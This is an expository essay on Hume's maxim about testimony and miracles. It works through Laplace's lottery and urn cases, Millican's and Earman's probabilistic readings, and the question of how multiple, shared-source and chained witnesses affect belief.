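In Part I of his essay, Hume writes that testimony to an extraordinary event loses force "in proportion as the fact is more or less unusual". Earman calls this the diminution principle. Most people would probably accept it without much thought, and the king of Siam seems to have reasoned this way. Price attacked the principle in his 1767 dissertation, arguing that most of the ordinary facts people believe were extremely improbable before anyone reported them.

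Butler had made the same observation three decades earlier. In *Of the Supposed Presumption Against a Revelation Considered as Miraculous*, a chapter of his *Analogy of Religion*, he says there is "a presumption of millions to one" against the life story of Caesar, or of anyone else, before we have any evidence for it. If somebody idly imagined a general who fought certain battles and died on a certain day, we would be sure that no such man had lived. Yet we believe the same story when a historian tells it. Butler inferred that any special presumption against miracles must be negligible, since evidence overcomes odds of millions to one whenever we believe an ordinary story.

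Campbell and Price both quoted this passage, as Thornhill-Miller and Millican (2017) note in *The Common-Core/Diversity Dilemma*. Campbell added an example about a comet. Someone who guesses at random that a comet will appear at a certain hour in a certain part of the sky is almost certainly wrong. But if one honest astronomer reports that a comet did appear there at that hour, nobody hesitates to believe him.

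Price's best example is a lottery in which 50,000 tickets are drawn one after another. The number of possible orders is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 50,000, so the odds against any particular order are extremely high. Yet we believe an ordinary witness who reports the order. Price thought that if Hume were right, we would have to reject the report, because false reports are much more common than that particular order.

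Price concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". He says testimony is false only when the witness means to deceive or has been deceived. Suppose a witness has no motive to lie and his senses mislead him one time in ten. According to Price, the witness's testimony will "communicate its own probability" to whatever he reports, so the odds in favour of the event will be nine to one, whether it was mildly surprising or almost incredible beforehand.

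### Laplace's lottery and urn

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out two cases in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814) that show where Price was right and wrong. Earman reprints the chapter containing them.

In the first case, a box holds a thousand numbers and one of them comes out. A witness who speaks falsely one time in ten announces that it was number 79. He may be telling the truth, or another number may have come out and he may have named 79 falsely. If he has no preference among the 999 false numbers, he will pick 79 in one false report out of 999. The probabilities, before he speaks, are:

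true report of 79 = 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

false report of 79 = 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000

The true report is nine times as probable as the false one, so once he has spoken, the probability that 79 came out is 9/10. With N numbers in the box and a witness who is right with probability r, it is:

(r/N) / [r/N + (1 − r)/N] = r

N cancels, so the witness passes on his own reliability however many numbers there are, just as Price said.

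In the second case, the box holds 999 black balls and one white one. The same witness announces that the white ball came out. If a black ball came out and he speaks falsely, he can only say "white", so there is no longer a factor of 1/999:

true report of white = 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

false report of white = 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000

The probability that the ball was white is 9/(9 + 999), which is 1 in 112. The general formula is:

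r / [r + (N − 1)(1 − r)]

Here N, the number of balls, does not cancel. The same witness's report makes the probability of a white ball 90 per cent if the urn holds two balls, 50 per cent if it holds ten, and about 1 in 111,000 if it holds a million. The diminution principle therefore holds for the urn but not for the lottery.

The white ball and number 79 were equally improbable beforehand, and the witness is equally honest in both cases, but he is much more likely to report white falsely than to report 79 falsely. When some other number has come out, he announces 79 only once in 9,990 draws, but when a black ball has come out, he announces white once in ten. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratio is 8,991 for the lottery report and 9 for the urn report, while the prior odds are 1 to 999 for both. Adding tickets to the lottery makes each number less likely to win and also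 less likely to be the one a mistaken witness names, whereas adding black balls to the urn makes white rarer without making a false report of white less likely.

Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, points out that the witness's beliefs about the urn can also matter. If he wrongly thought that every ball was a different colour, he would have many colours to choose from when he made a mistake. A false report of white would then become less likely as the number of balls grew, and the case would be more like a lottery.

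### Where Price went wrong

Price also imagines a person who takes a ball in the dark from a heap of black and white ones and reports that it is black. If this person is wrong once in ten times, Price says, the odds are nine to one that the ball is black, whether the heap holds 33 black balls in a hundred, or ten, or only one. By Laplace's method, the probability that the ball is black is about 82 per cent for the first heap, 50 per cent for the second and 8 per cent for the third. With one black ball in the hundred, a thousand draws would produce about 10 black balls and 990 white ones. The person would correctly report 9 of the black ones and wrongly report 99 of the white ones as black, so only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball would be true.

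Price seems to have gone wrong because "wrong once in ten times" has two meanings. It can mean that the witness misreports one in ten of the things he sees, or that one in ten of his reports is false. Millican observes that Price begins with the first meaning and moves towards the second. If nine in ten of a man's reports of black balls are true, the next such report is probably true. Price calls a similar claim "so plainly true as to be trifling". But the proportion of these reports that are true depends on how common black balls are, so it can't stay at nine in ten as they become rarer.

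Price's example of a newspaper has the same weakness. He supposes that a paper is right two times in three when it reports uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets or a man's death by lightning. He says it would be absurd to reject all such stories as more extraordinary than a mistake by the newspaper. That is true if someone has checked stories of this sort and found two-thirds of them correct. But we can't infer from that record whether to believe the same paper when it reports that a man has lived to be four hundred.

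The answer in Price's example of a die depends on what the witness is asked and how his errors are distributed. A witness who is wrong half the time reports that a particular face came up on both of two throws, against which the odds were 35 to 1. Price says that there is now an even chance that it did. He is right if the witness names the result of each throw and his errors fall evenly on the other 35 possible pairs. But if we ask the witness only whether two sixes came up, and half of his answers are wrong whatever happened, his answer gives us no evidence, and the probability of two sixes stays at 1 in 36.

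Butler's argument also depends on treating every report like a report of a lottery result. A detailed life of Caesar is improbable because it is one of millions of lives a man might have led, but a historian inventing a life would be just as unlikely to invent that one. The presumption of millions to one against it therefore roughly cancels out. An additional presumption against miracles would cancel only if people were correspondingly unlikely to invent miracles, and Butler gives no reason to think they are.

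### Witnesses with a stake in the report

Price thought that strange stories often deserve suspicion because they tempt people to lie. We would readily believe that number 1,500 was drawn first in a lottery but would hesitate to believe that number 1 was, although the two were equally probable. If a man told us that he had walked past a lottery and heard his own age, the day of the month and the year drawn together, we would hardly believe him. But if he gave us only the numbers, and we noticed the coincidence ourselves, we would have no special reason to doubt him.

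In another of his examples, some people bet before a lottery that a certain number will come out first. If a person who knows of the bet tells them that it did, they will hardly believe him, even if he has no money on it. But they will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet and reports the same number, because he would probably not name that number unless it had come out first.

Laplace put numbers on this kind of suspicion. Suppose that the witness gains something by announcing number 79, so that when he speaks falsely he names it one time in nine instead of one time in 999. The probability of a false report of 79 rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000:

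999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/9 = 111/10,000

The probability of a true report is still 9/10,000, so the probability that 79 came out falls from 9/10 to 9/120, or 7.5 per cent. Laplace adds that the same interest would make the witness more eager to announce 79 when it did come out. Even if he always announced it then, the probability would rise only to 10/121, a little over 8 per cent. The pleasure people take in telling of wonders weakens their reports of them in the same way.

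Price thinks he can admit all this and still defend the miracles of the New Testament. If we had no more reason to doubt the apostles' honesty about the resurrection than about the crucifixion, he says, we would have to believe both accounts. He thinks this is nearly the case, because they tell both in the same artless way. But even on Price's own account, a marvel gives people a motive to deceive, and founders of a religion have obvious reasons to want their teacher to have risen. An artless style is not much evidence against such a motive. Price also assumes that people perceive strange things as accurately as familiar ones. This is probably true of his man eight feet tall, but not of a figure glimpsed at dawn near a tomb.

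Earman thinks there is no general answer to whether the diminution principle applies to reports of religious miracles, because it depends on the details of the case. Suppose a witness says a man walked across a lake. If the only alternative is an empty lake, which always looks the same, the case resembles the urn, and the report loses force as walking on water becomes less probable. But there are other possibilities, such as a man hanging from a balloon by wires too thin to see. Each would look different to the witness and might lead to a different mistake, as in the lottery.

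The urn also shows what is right in the Roman saying about not believing a story even from Cato. If a witness sometimes lies or makes mistakes about black balls, we can add enough of them to make his report of a white one incredible. But however many balls there are, a sufficiently accurate witness's report could still make it probable that the ball was white. With a million balls, he would have to call a black ball white less than about once in a million times. As Earman says, for every fallible witness there is some story we should not believe from him, but it doesn't follow that there is a story we should not believe however reliable the witness.

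### Hume's maxim as a statement about probabilities

If "more miraculous" means "less probable", Hume's maxim compares the probability of a miracle with the probability that the testimony to it is false. Hume seems to think testimony establishes an event when it makes the event more probable than not. Philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities he had in mind.

Price thought that the event's probability had to be its probability before anyone testified, since the whole dispute is about what to believe afterwards. Earman finds him unclear about the other side of the comparison, but thinks that this formula fits best:

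Pr(M) > Pr(not-M | t)

If Hume meant this, his maxim is false. In Laplace's lottery, the probability before the report that 79 was drawn is 1 in 1,000, and the probability that the report is false is 1 in 10. The condition fails because the second probability is a hundred times the first, yet after the report the probability that 79 was drawn is 90 per cent.

Earman prefers to take the testimony into account on both sides, because Hume describes a hearer who knows that the witness has spoken:

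Pr(M | t) > Pr(not-M | t)

These two probabilities add up to 1, so the first exceeds the second exactly when it exceeds one half. The maxim then means that testimony doesn't make a miracle more probable than not unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. This is true but doesn't help the hearer. Campbell had made the same complaint in 1762. He replaced "miraculous" with "improbable" in the maxim and called the result a certain truth, though "the least significant" that anyone had ever announced so solemnly. He also complained that Hume gave no rule for measuring the size of a miracle.

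In 1991 two philosophers independently proposed a reading between these extremes. Gillies (1991), in *A Bayesian proof of a humean principle*, set out to express Hume's principle formally and prove it, and Jordan Howard Sobel published a similar proposal in the same year. As Earman reports it, their condition is:

Pr(M) > Pr(not-M & t)

The right-hand side is the probability, before anyone has spoken, that the event will not happen and the witness will say that it did. If M is more probable than not given t, then M with a true report is more probable than not-M with a false one. M alone is at least as probable as M with a true report, so M is also more probable than not-M with a false report, as the condition requires. The condition gives the right answer in both of Laplace's cases, since 1/1,000 is greater than 1/10,000 for the lottery and less than 999/10,000 for the urn.

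Worthless testimony can also satisfy this condition. Millican (1993), in *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles*, imagines a fraud called Psychic Sam, who advertises predictions for local lotteries, hoping that one will come true and make him famous. In one lottery, the organisers print 9,999 tickets but sell only 3,247, and a woman buys the last one sold, number 3,247. Her chance of winning is 1 in 3,247. The chance that Sam predicts her number is 1 in 9,999, and the chance that he does so falsely is slightly smaller. Sobel's condition holds, but Sam knows nothing about the draw, so his prediction doesn't change her chance of winning. Hume writes that the witness can command his belief "then, and not till then", which suggests that he wanted a condition that was sufficient as well as necessary.

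In that paper, Millican favoured, with reservations, the formula that Earman later adopted. He admitted that it was nearly a tautology but thought that Hume might still have had a useful point, since people often forget to consider how improbable an event was before it was reported. In his 2013 reply to Earman, he argues that the formula doesn't fit Hume's text. Hume weighs the strength of the testimony, "considered apart and in itself", against the strangeness of the event, whereas both sides of Earman's formula already include the result of that weighing. Millican seems right, because Hume was offering a method for reaching a verdict, and one can't apply Earman's formula without having already reached it.

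Hume also writes of testimony "of such a kind", which suggests that he had in mind how often testimony of that kind is false, whatever it reports. Let f be this rate of falsehood and m the probability of the event before the report. Millican works out the maxim as follows:

true report = m × (1 − f)

false report = (1 − m) × f

When we multiply these out, the −mf terms cancel, so the true report is more probable exactly when f < m, that is, when testimony of this kind is false less often than events of this kind happen. This is recognisably Hume's maxim, and it is not trivial. But it is correct only if the witness is equally reliable whatever has happened and a false report can take only one form.

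The second half of the maxim is harder to defend. Hume says that even when testimony passes his test, we must deduct the weaker evidence from the stronger before deciding how firmly to believe. Earman objects that this counts the contrary evidence twice. If a report has made an event 60 per cent probable, that figure already reflects how improbable the event was before the report, so no further deduction is needed.

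### A disease, a draw and a lottery

Millican tests the maxim on non-religious examples. In the first, a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took the test, about 1,000 of them would have the condition, and 999 of these would test positive, but so would 999,999 of the people without it. A person who tests positive therefore has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition.

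When Millican put a similar question to students and others, most of them answered 99.9 per cent. They neglected the base rate, which is how common the condition is before anyone is tested, an error made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Applying Hume's maxim would have prevented it. The test is wrong one time in a thousand and the condition is much rarer than that, so a positive result is more likely to be a mistake. The maxim also gives the right threshold, since a positive result would make the condition more likely than not if more than one person in a thousand had it.

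The maxim works here because the test has only two possible results and is equally accurate in both directions. Human witnesses rarely meet these conditions. Millican mentions someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight, who may well be more likely to mistake a floating log for a monster than to make the opposite mistake.

A newspaper that reports a daily prize draw causes more trouble. The draw has four possible outcomes. B is a hundred times less likely than A, C a hundred times less likely than B, and D a hundred times less likely than C. The newspaper prints the right outcome 97 per cent of the time, and each of the three wrong ones 1 per cent of the time. Millican calculates what we should expect in 101,010,100 draws:

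| Outcome | Times it happens | Times the newspaper reports it | True reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000,000 | 97,010,101 | 97,000,000 | 99.99% |
| B | 1,000,000 | 1,970,101 | 970,000 | 49.24% |
| C | 10,000 | 1,019,701 | 9,700 | 0.95% |
| D | 100 | 1,010,197 | 97 | less than 0.01% |

The diminution principle holds in this case. The same newspaper, with 97 per cent accuracy, is almost certainly right when it reports A but almost certainly wrong when it reports D.

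But Hume's maxim sets the standard too high. B happens in about 1 per cent of draws, so by the maxim a report of B should be credible only if the newspaper is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Yet a report of B makes B almost as likely as not even if the newspaper is wrong 3 per cent of the time. The same is true at an error rate of about 0.03 per cent for C, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of draws, and 0.0003 per cent for D, which happens in about 0.0001 per cent. The maxim is too strict by a factor of three each time because the newspaper can be wrong in three ways, and only a third of its errors produce any particular false report.

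In an ordinary lottery, the maxim is too strict by a much larger factor, 999. Millican supposes that there are 1,000 tickets and that a careless newspaper clerk records the winning number correctly 99 per cent of the time. A reader who holds ticket 718 sees that number in the newspaper. The clerk's error rate, 1 per cent, is ten times the ticket's chance of winning, so by Hume's maxim she should not believe that she has won. But the probability of a true report of 718 is 0.099 per cent and that of a false one is 0.001 per cent, so she can be 99 per cent sure that she has won.

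Most everyday reports resemble reports of lottery results. Millican (2013) imagines a BBC radio announcement that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if one such announcement in twenty contained a mistake, a listener would be right to believe this one. If a favourite had won without incident, a mistaken announcer would have been very unlikely to report a Foinavon win and a pile-up at that fence.

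### Millican's repair

Millican therefore replaces the general rate of falsehood with the probability of one particular false report. His revised maxim is that testimony raises the probability of an improbable event above one half only if the event itself is more probable than a report of it would be if it had not happened.

Thornhill-Miller and Millican derive this as follows. Let m be the probability of the event, T the probability that witnesses report it if it happens, and F the probability that they report it if it does not.

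1. A report makes the event more probable than not only if a true report was more probable than a false one, so (1 − m) × F < m × T.
2. For a very improbable event, T ≤ 1 − m. This means that the event is no more likely to happen than to go unreported if it does happen.
3. Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by F gives T × F ≤ (1 − m) × F.
4. Putting the first and third steps together gives T × F < m × T.
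5. Dividing by T gives F < m.

In both the lottery with the careless clerk and Laplace's urn, m is 1 in 1,000. The lottery report passes easily because F is only 1 in 99,900, while the urn report fails because F is 1 in 10.

Earman considered the condition F < m as a reading of Hume's maxim and rejected it because it has exceptions. It does, but they hardly matter here. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a witness always reports it when it happens and also reports it once in every thousand times when it doesn't. F then equals m, so the report fails the test, but given the report, the event is very slightly more probable than not. For improbable events, such exceptions require a witness who is almost certain to report the event when it happens, and even then F can be only slightly larger than m.

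More importantly, a report can pass the test and still be worthless. Psychic Sam passes because he falsely names the woman's number only once in 9,999 times, which is less than her 1 in 3,247 chance of winning. But his report is no evidence that her number will win, because he would be no more likely to name it if it were going to win. So a hearer should also ask how likely the witness would be to give the report if it were true. The inequality in the first step of the derivation is the full test because it includes both probabilities. The revised maxim is a simpler check that deals only with false reports.

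Millican admits that the revised maxim achieves less than Hume wanted. A hearer can't use it to dismiss every report of a miracle without examining the witnesses, because he has to find out how often people falsely report that sort of event. Hume discusses this psychological question only in Part II of his essay. Thornhill-Miller and Millican think that if people commonly report miracles when nothing supernatural has happened, such reports are weak evidence for the supernatural.

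Earman derives much the same condition in his own way but is less impressed by it. Suppose that an exception to a well-established law has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. A religious enthusiast's report of it can't make it credible if enthusiasts invent or imagine such things appreciably more often than that, as they surely do. Earman calls this a platitude in a useful quantitative form, and says that Hume's opponents would have agreed with it but estimated the probabilities differently. Those opponents could also disagree with Hume about which group a witness belongs to. Enthusiasts in general may often report false miracles, but witnesses who think that faith should not depend on miracles, and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record, may do so very rarely. Someone who uses the right formula can therefore still get the wrong answer by applying the wrong group's rate of false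 reports to a witness.

### How often an ambassador would invent hard water

Suppose, for illustration, that one sober ambassador in fifty would make something up if a king asked him about the peculiarities of his own country, though the real rate is unknown. By Hume's maxim, as Millican first works it out, the king should believe that water can freeze solid only if he had given this a probability of more than 1 in 50 beforehand, and he had probably given it much less.

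But an ambassador who wanted to make something up could choose among giants, sea monsters, burning mountains and a great many other things. Suppose that one invention in two hundred would be about water that people can walk on. The probability of this particular false report is then 1/50 × 1/200, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that if Dutch water does freeze, there is an even chance that the ambassador would mention it in such a conversation. The report is then 5,000 times likelier if ice exists than if it doesn't, and the king's conclusion depends on where he starts:

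| Probability of ice before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

If the king had thought about how molten metal hardens, he might start near the top of the table, and the ambassador's word would nearly convince him. If he believed instead that water is liquid by nature, he might start near the bottom and would be right to remain unconvinced.

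The figure of one invention in two hundred matters as much as the king's starting point. If Dutch sailors liked to joke to people in hot countries about hard water, the ambassador might have picked up the joke. Suppose one invention in ten was about hard water. A king who began at 1 in 1,000 would then end at 20 per cent instead of 83. This resembles Laplace's witness with a stake in number 79, because a story that people like to tell is more likely to come up when they are not telling the truth.

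A detail makes the ambassador's story more credible only if it is likelier to appear in a true story than in an invented one. The king can't conclude that the story is too specific to have been invented, because each added detail makes the event less probable as well as the invention. If the ambassador had said that the canal froze on a Tuesday, the king should not believe him any more for that, since an invented story is as likely to name Tuesday as a true one. But the ambassador also said that water hardens only in cold weather, and then only sometimes. An honest man would have to mention these limits, while someone inventing a wonder would have little reason to, so they count somewhat in his favour. His claim that the ice would bear an elephant does not, since someone joking with a king of Siam would be likely to think of an elephant.

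The same calculation supports the king's change of mind about the ambassador. The king had thought him a sober, fair man, and in these examples he starts by assuming only a 2 per cent chance that such a man would make something up. If he also initially gave ice a probability of 1 in 10,000, then after hearing the story he should think it about 67 per cent likely that the ambassador invented it. The ambassador's manner hasn't changed, but the strangeness of his story is evidence about whether he is telling the truth. If the king began at one in a million, the figure is 99.5 per cent, slightly less than the certainty he claimed.

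## Many witnesses and shared sources

A king who initially thought there was a one in a million chance that ice existed would still think it very unlikely after hearing the ambassador. But he could send for a second Dutchman and then a third, and if they all told the same story, he would presumably have to believe it at some point. In the 1690s, mathematicians and clergymen began trying to calculate that point.

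### An essay of 1699

In October 1699 the clergyman Edmund Gibson sent an anonymous essay to Hans Sloane, secretary of the Royal Society, for the Society's journal. Gibson complained in *Letter 0601* of Sloane's papers that a recent article in the journal had given deists and atheists an advantage. Scholars now attribute the essay to George Hooper, later bishop of Bath and Wells.

Hooper, in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, measures belief by what a person would pay for insurance. Suppose that a man brings news of a gift of £1,200, and the hearer would give at most a sixth of the sum to insure himself against the news being false. The man has then given him five-sixths of certainty. If a second man of equal credit brings the same news, Hooper reasons that he supplies five-sixths of the sixth that was missing, which leaves only 1/36. A third man leaves 1/216. In general,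 if each witness gives a certainty of a, N witnesses together give:

1 − (1 − a)ᴺ

By this rule, ten witnesses, each worth half of certainty, together produce odds of 1,023 to 1. That can't be right, because if ten people who haven't seen a coin land all guess heads, the rule makes the hearer almost certain of heads, even though each guess leaves him at one half, which Hooper himself treats as an even bet. If they all guessed tails, he would be just as certain of tails. The mistake is that Hooper credits each witness with all the belief the hearer has after the testimony, including what the hearer already believed.

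Earman notes that the statistician Karl Pearson approved of the rule and gave a shorter argument for it. The gift is unreal only if every witness is lying, so we multiply the chances that each one lies. But one could argue just as well that the gift is real only if every witness is telling the truth, and multiply the chances that each one does. A second witness would then lower the probability from 5/6 to 25/36.

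Hooper's odds for one and two reports happen to agree with Bayes' theorem if the gift had a prior probability of 5/12 and each report is seven times as likely if the news is true as if it is false. One report then gives odds of 5 to 1, and two give 35 to 1. A third raises the odds to 245 to 1, whereas Hooper's figure is 215 to 1.

### Babbage's reply to Hume

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, argued against Hume from the combined testimony of many witnesses in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1838; Earman reprints a chapter). Babbage accepted Hume's maxim and thought most attempts to refute Hume were sophistry. He objected only to the further claim, which he attributed to Hume, that no number of witnesses could satisfy the maxim.

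Babbage supposes that a witness is right 99 times in 100. Two such witnesses, if independent, will both be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and six will all be wrong once in a million million. Babbage puts the chance of a resurrection, judged only from past deaths, at one in 200,000 million. So six independent witnesses are less likely to all be wrong than a resurrection is to happen.

Babbage does this more carefully in a note. If a million million people have died and none has come back, the chance that the next one will is about one in a million million, by the rule that Bayes and Price used. Suppose that each witness tells one falsehood for every ten truths. If twelve of them agree that someone has come back, the odds are almost exactly even, and a thirteenth makes the resurrection about ten times likelier than not. On a stricter reading of Hume, the chance that the witnesses are wrong, given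 their testimony, must be smaller than the chance of a resurrection was before it. He finds that 25 witnesses are enough for that too. If a sceptic made the prior a thousand times smaller, three more witnesses would restore the odds.

Let m be the prior probability of the event, p the probability that a witness reports it if it happened, and q the probability that he reports it if it did not. If N independent witnesses all report it, then:

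posterior odds = m/(1 − m) × (p/q)ᴺ

Babbage assumes that witnesses speak the truth more often than not. Earman points out that they needn't, as long as p is greater than q. Suppose that witnesses report an event 80 per cent of the time when it has happened (p) and 60 per cent of the time when it hasn't (q). When it hasn't happened, they are wrong more often than right. But each report still multiplies the odds by 4/3, so 49 reports would make an event with a prior of one in a million more probable than not. If p equals q, the reports don't change the odds, however many there are. If q is greater than p, each new report makes the event less probable. If the prior probability m is zero, no number of reports can raise it.

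Many witnesses can also fail to establish an event when they differ in quality. Suppose each stood further from the event than the last, and their likelihood ratios are 3/2, 5/4, 9/8 and so on, each half as far above 1 as the one before. Even infinitely many such witnesses would multiply the odds by less than 2.4.

If an event has a prior probability of one in a million, and each witness reports it with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.1 if it did not, then each report multiplies the odds by nine. Six reports raise the probability to about 0.35, and seven to about 0.83. No single witness would satisfy Hume's maxim, since each is wrong one time in ten and the event has only one chance in a million. Holder (1998), in *Hume on Miracles: Bayesian Interpretation, Multiple Testimony, and the Existence of God*, argues that testimonies that are insufficient individually can in principle combine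 in this way to make a single miracle highly probable. He thinks they can do the same for the claim that at least one of a set of miracles happened.

Earman finds that reports of different miracles accumulate less easily than reports of the same one. If two witnesses to different miracles both meet the condition on p and q, and each miracle would make the other more likely, then together they make it more probable that some miracle happened than either would alone. But a hearer who supposes that the first thousand reports were all false will expect the next to be false too. As reports accumulate, the probability that some miracle happened approaches certainty only if each new witness is good enough to overcome that expectation.

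Laplace showed that reports of different events can weaken one another. One witness says that a man was dead a fortnight ago, and another says that he was alive yesterday. Neither statement is surprising alone. Laplace compares this to two urns, one with a million white balls and the other with a million black. Somebody moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws from the second urn. Two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, report a white ball at their respective draws. If both are right, the second draw picked out the only white ball among a million black ones. Given their reports, the probability that both are right is about 1 in 222,000. Bishop Sherlock's division of the resurrection into a death and a later meeting has the same problem.

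### One mistake behind many reports

The formula requires independent witnesses, but this doesn't mean that their reports are unrelated. When one person says that it is raining, we expect the next to say so too, because both can see the rain. Reports are independent in the required sense if, given the truth of the matter, one report tells us nothing further about another. With E for the event and R₁ and R₂ for the reports:

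Pr(R₂ | E and R₁) = Pr(R₂ | E)

Pr(R₂ | not-E and R₁) = Pr(R₂ | not-E)

Copying breaks the second condition. If one newspaper takes its stories from another, it will probably repeat the other's false stories. The writers of the later Gospels knew earlier ones, so agreement among the four is weaker evidence than agreement among four strangers would be. People also copy without meaning to. Someone who glimpses a robber and then hears another witness describe a clown mask may later remember seeing the mask.

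A shared interest has the same effect without any copying. If some of the 120 witnesses to Mademoiselle le Franc's cure were willing to swear falsely for the Jansenist cause, others who cared about it probably were too. A shared illusion can mislead even honest witnesses. If she had never been as ill as she looked, all 120 could have been wrong for the same reason.

Laplace considers two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn. If the urn held 100 numbers, the odds that they are right are 2,079 to 1. If it held only two, the odds are 21 to 1. The odds are higher with 100 numbers because two people who err separately will seldom name the same wrong number out of 99. Laplace explicitly assumes that the witnesses haven't secretly agreed on what to say, since if they had, they would name the same number every time.

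Suppose the witnesses in the example with a prior of one in a million can also share an error. If the event did not happen, there is one chance in a thousand that a single mistake, such as trusting the same forged letter, leads them all to report it. Otherwise they err separately, as before. The probability of a unanimous false report is then at least about 1 in 1,000, while that of a unanimous true report is at most 1 in 1,000,000. So the odds in favour of the event cannot exceed 1 to 1,000, however many witnesses report it.

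| Witnesses who agree | Probability of the event if they are independent | Probability with the chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009% | 0.0009% |
| 4 | 0.65% | 0.06% |
| 6 | 35% | 0.05% |
| 7 | 83% | 0.05% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 0.01% |

The probability in the last column falls after the fourth witness. Each real observer misses the event one time in ten, so if it happened, there is only about a 12 per cent chance that all twenty would report it. A shared error makes them agree every time. Perfect agreement among many fallible people is therefore some reason to suspect a common source.

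If s is the chance of a shared error, no number of witnesses can have a joint likelihood ratio above 1/s. To believe them, the hearer needs s to be smaller than the prior probability of the event. This is Millican's revised maxim, with the crowd treated as a single witness. The king of Siam would gain little from questioning seven Dutch sailors if they might all be repeating the same joke about water turning hard. He would do better to question one Dutchman and one Persian merchant who had wintered in Russia, because they would be less likely to share an error.

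### Witnesses in sealed cells

Earman saw no difficulty in principle in arranging for witnesses to be independent. Millican is puzzled by the word "arranging" and asks whether we should set up a rigorous experiment and wait for a miracle. He also replies that independence isn't enough, because the hearer must know that the witnesses are independent. When followers of a religion spread a miracle story, he thinks it will almost always be more reasonable to suspect collusion or a shared delusion than to believe the story.

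The philosopher Arif Ahmed imagined almost exactly that in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015). Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) describes the set-up. Ahmed's building reverses Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard can watch every cell, so the people in the cells all watch one stage. A self-proclaimed prophet has announced a miracle there for a certain time. The witnesses are sceptical, honest and sensible, and have never had any contact with one another, even indirectly. Each writes down what he saw and leaves. They all report that a man of about 150 pounds walked across a tank of water with nothing to hold him up.

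Nobody in the building could have colluded, but Ahmed argues that the reports still aren't independent in the sense that Babbage's theorem requires. Suppose the man on the stage knows that he used a trick. If he opens the first report and finds that the trick fooled that witness, he learns that it was a good trick and expects the next report to say the same. So, given that no miracle happened, one report is still evidence of what another will say. The same holds if the miracle was real, since the first report shows that people in the cells could see it clearly.

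The reason is that "no miracle happened" covers several possibilities, including a clumsy trick that fooled hardly anyone and a perfect one that fooled everybody. A long run of agreeing reports rules out the clumsy trick but not the perfect one. Suppose the hearer first gives the miracle one chance in a million and the perfect trick one in a thousand. After enough reports, the probability of the trick is about 99.9 per cent and that of the miracle about 0.1 per cent. Both have risen about a thousandfold, so the trick is still a thousand times likelier, and further reports from the cells won't change that ratio.

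The result depends on what the hearer believes beforehand. Someone who already thought a miracle more likely than a perfect illusion would come to believe in the miracle. Ahmed replies that even religious people ought to begin with some doubt about any particular miracle, since they reject most of the miracles they hear of, especially those of other religions. That seems a fair description of most believers, though it may not apply to one who already trusts this prophet.

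The argument also applies only to more evidence of the same kind. If some witnesses had helped to build the stage, and others had watched from above and below the tank, a trick that fooled the audience would probably not have fooled them. If the chance of an illusion that fooled all of them was one in ten million, and their reports agreed, the miracle could become about ten times more likely than the illusion. Similarly, ten laboratories may confirm that DNA from a crime scene is the suspect's, but their tests can't show whether he left it there on an innocent visit. A witness who saw him elsewhere at the time of the crime might help to settle that.

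Holder and Ahmed needn't disagree about the mathematics, because Babbage's and Holder's results concern independent witnesses, and Ahmed showed that witnesses can fail to be independent even if they have never met. But his general conclusion, that reports from witnesses who haven't colluded can't undermine Hume's argument, seems too broad. A careful investigator can choose witnesses whom no single trick is likely to fool, such as the people of every country in Hume's example of the eight days of darkness.

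### Chains and copies

Hooper's essay also covers reports that pass through several people before reaching the hearer. If each person conveys five-sixths of the certainty he received, the hearer gets 25/36 of full certainty from the second person and 125/216 from the third. Hooper compared this to discounting money. At 6 per cent interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth about half as much today, and a report that loses credit at the same rate is about as likely to be true as false after twelve people have passed it on. He thought written reports kept their credit much longer. If a text loses about one part in a hundred at each copying, it takes some seventy copyings to lose half its credit. Since each copy may last 100 or even 200 years, this could take 7,000 or even 14,000 years.

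John Craig, a Scottish mathematician, was less hopeful. *Forecasting the Second Coming*, by benarmus, quotes the aim of Craig's 1699 book: to find how long it would take for the probability of the written history of Christ to vanish. Craig assumed that Christ would return before then. According to Laplace, he put the date 1,454 years after he wrote, or around the year 3150. Laplace thought the analysis faulty and the assumption bizarre.

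Hooper's multiplication treats the loss of evidence for an event as evidence against it. Laplace found that as a chain grows longer, the probability of the event returns to what it was before anyone testified. Suppose an eyewitness answers a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, and each later person passes on the answer he heard with the same accuracy. The likelihood ratio is 9 for the eyewitness, 4.6 for the second person, 3.1 for the third and only 1.2 for the tenth. After a hundred retellings, a story that it rained in London one November would still be quite believable, because it often rains there in November. A story of a resurrection would also return to its prior probability, which for most hearers is tiny.

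In the *Treatise*, Hume tried to answer a "celebrated argument" against Christianity, which held that if testimony loses some force at every link, it must eventually lose all of it. Hume replied that the links between us and ancient history are all of the same kind and depend on "the fidelity of Printers and Copyists", so a reader who trusts one edition to reproduce the last has no new reason to doubt the next. Earman suspects that Hume was willing to defend the Gospels here because he saw a greater danger in calculations like Craig's. Hume's defence does remove the grounds for Craig's date.

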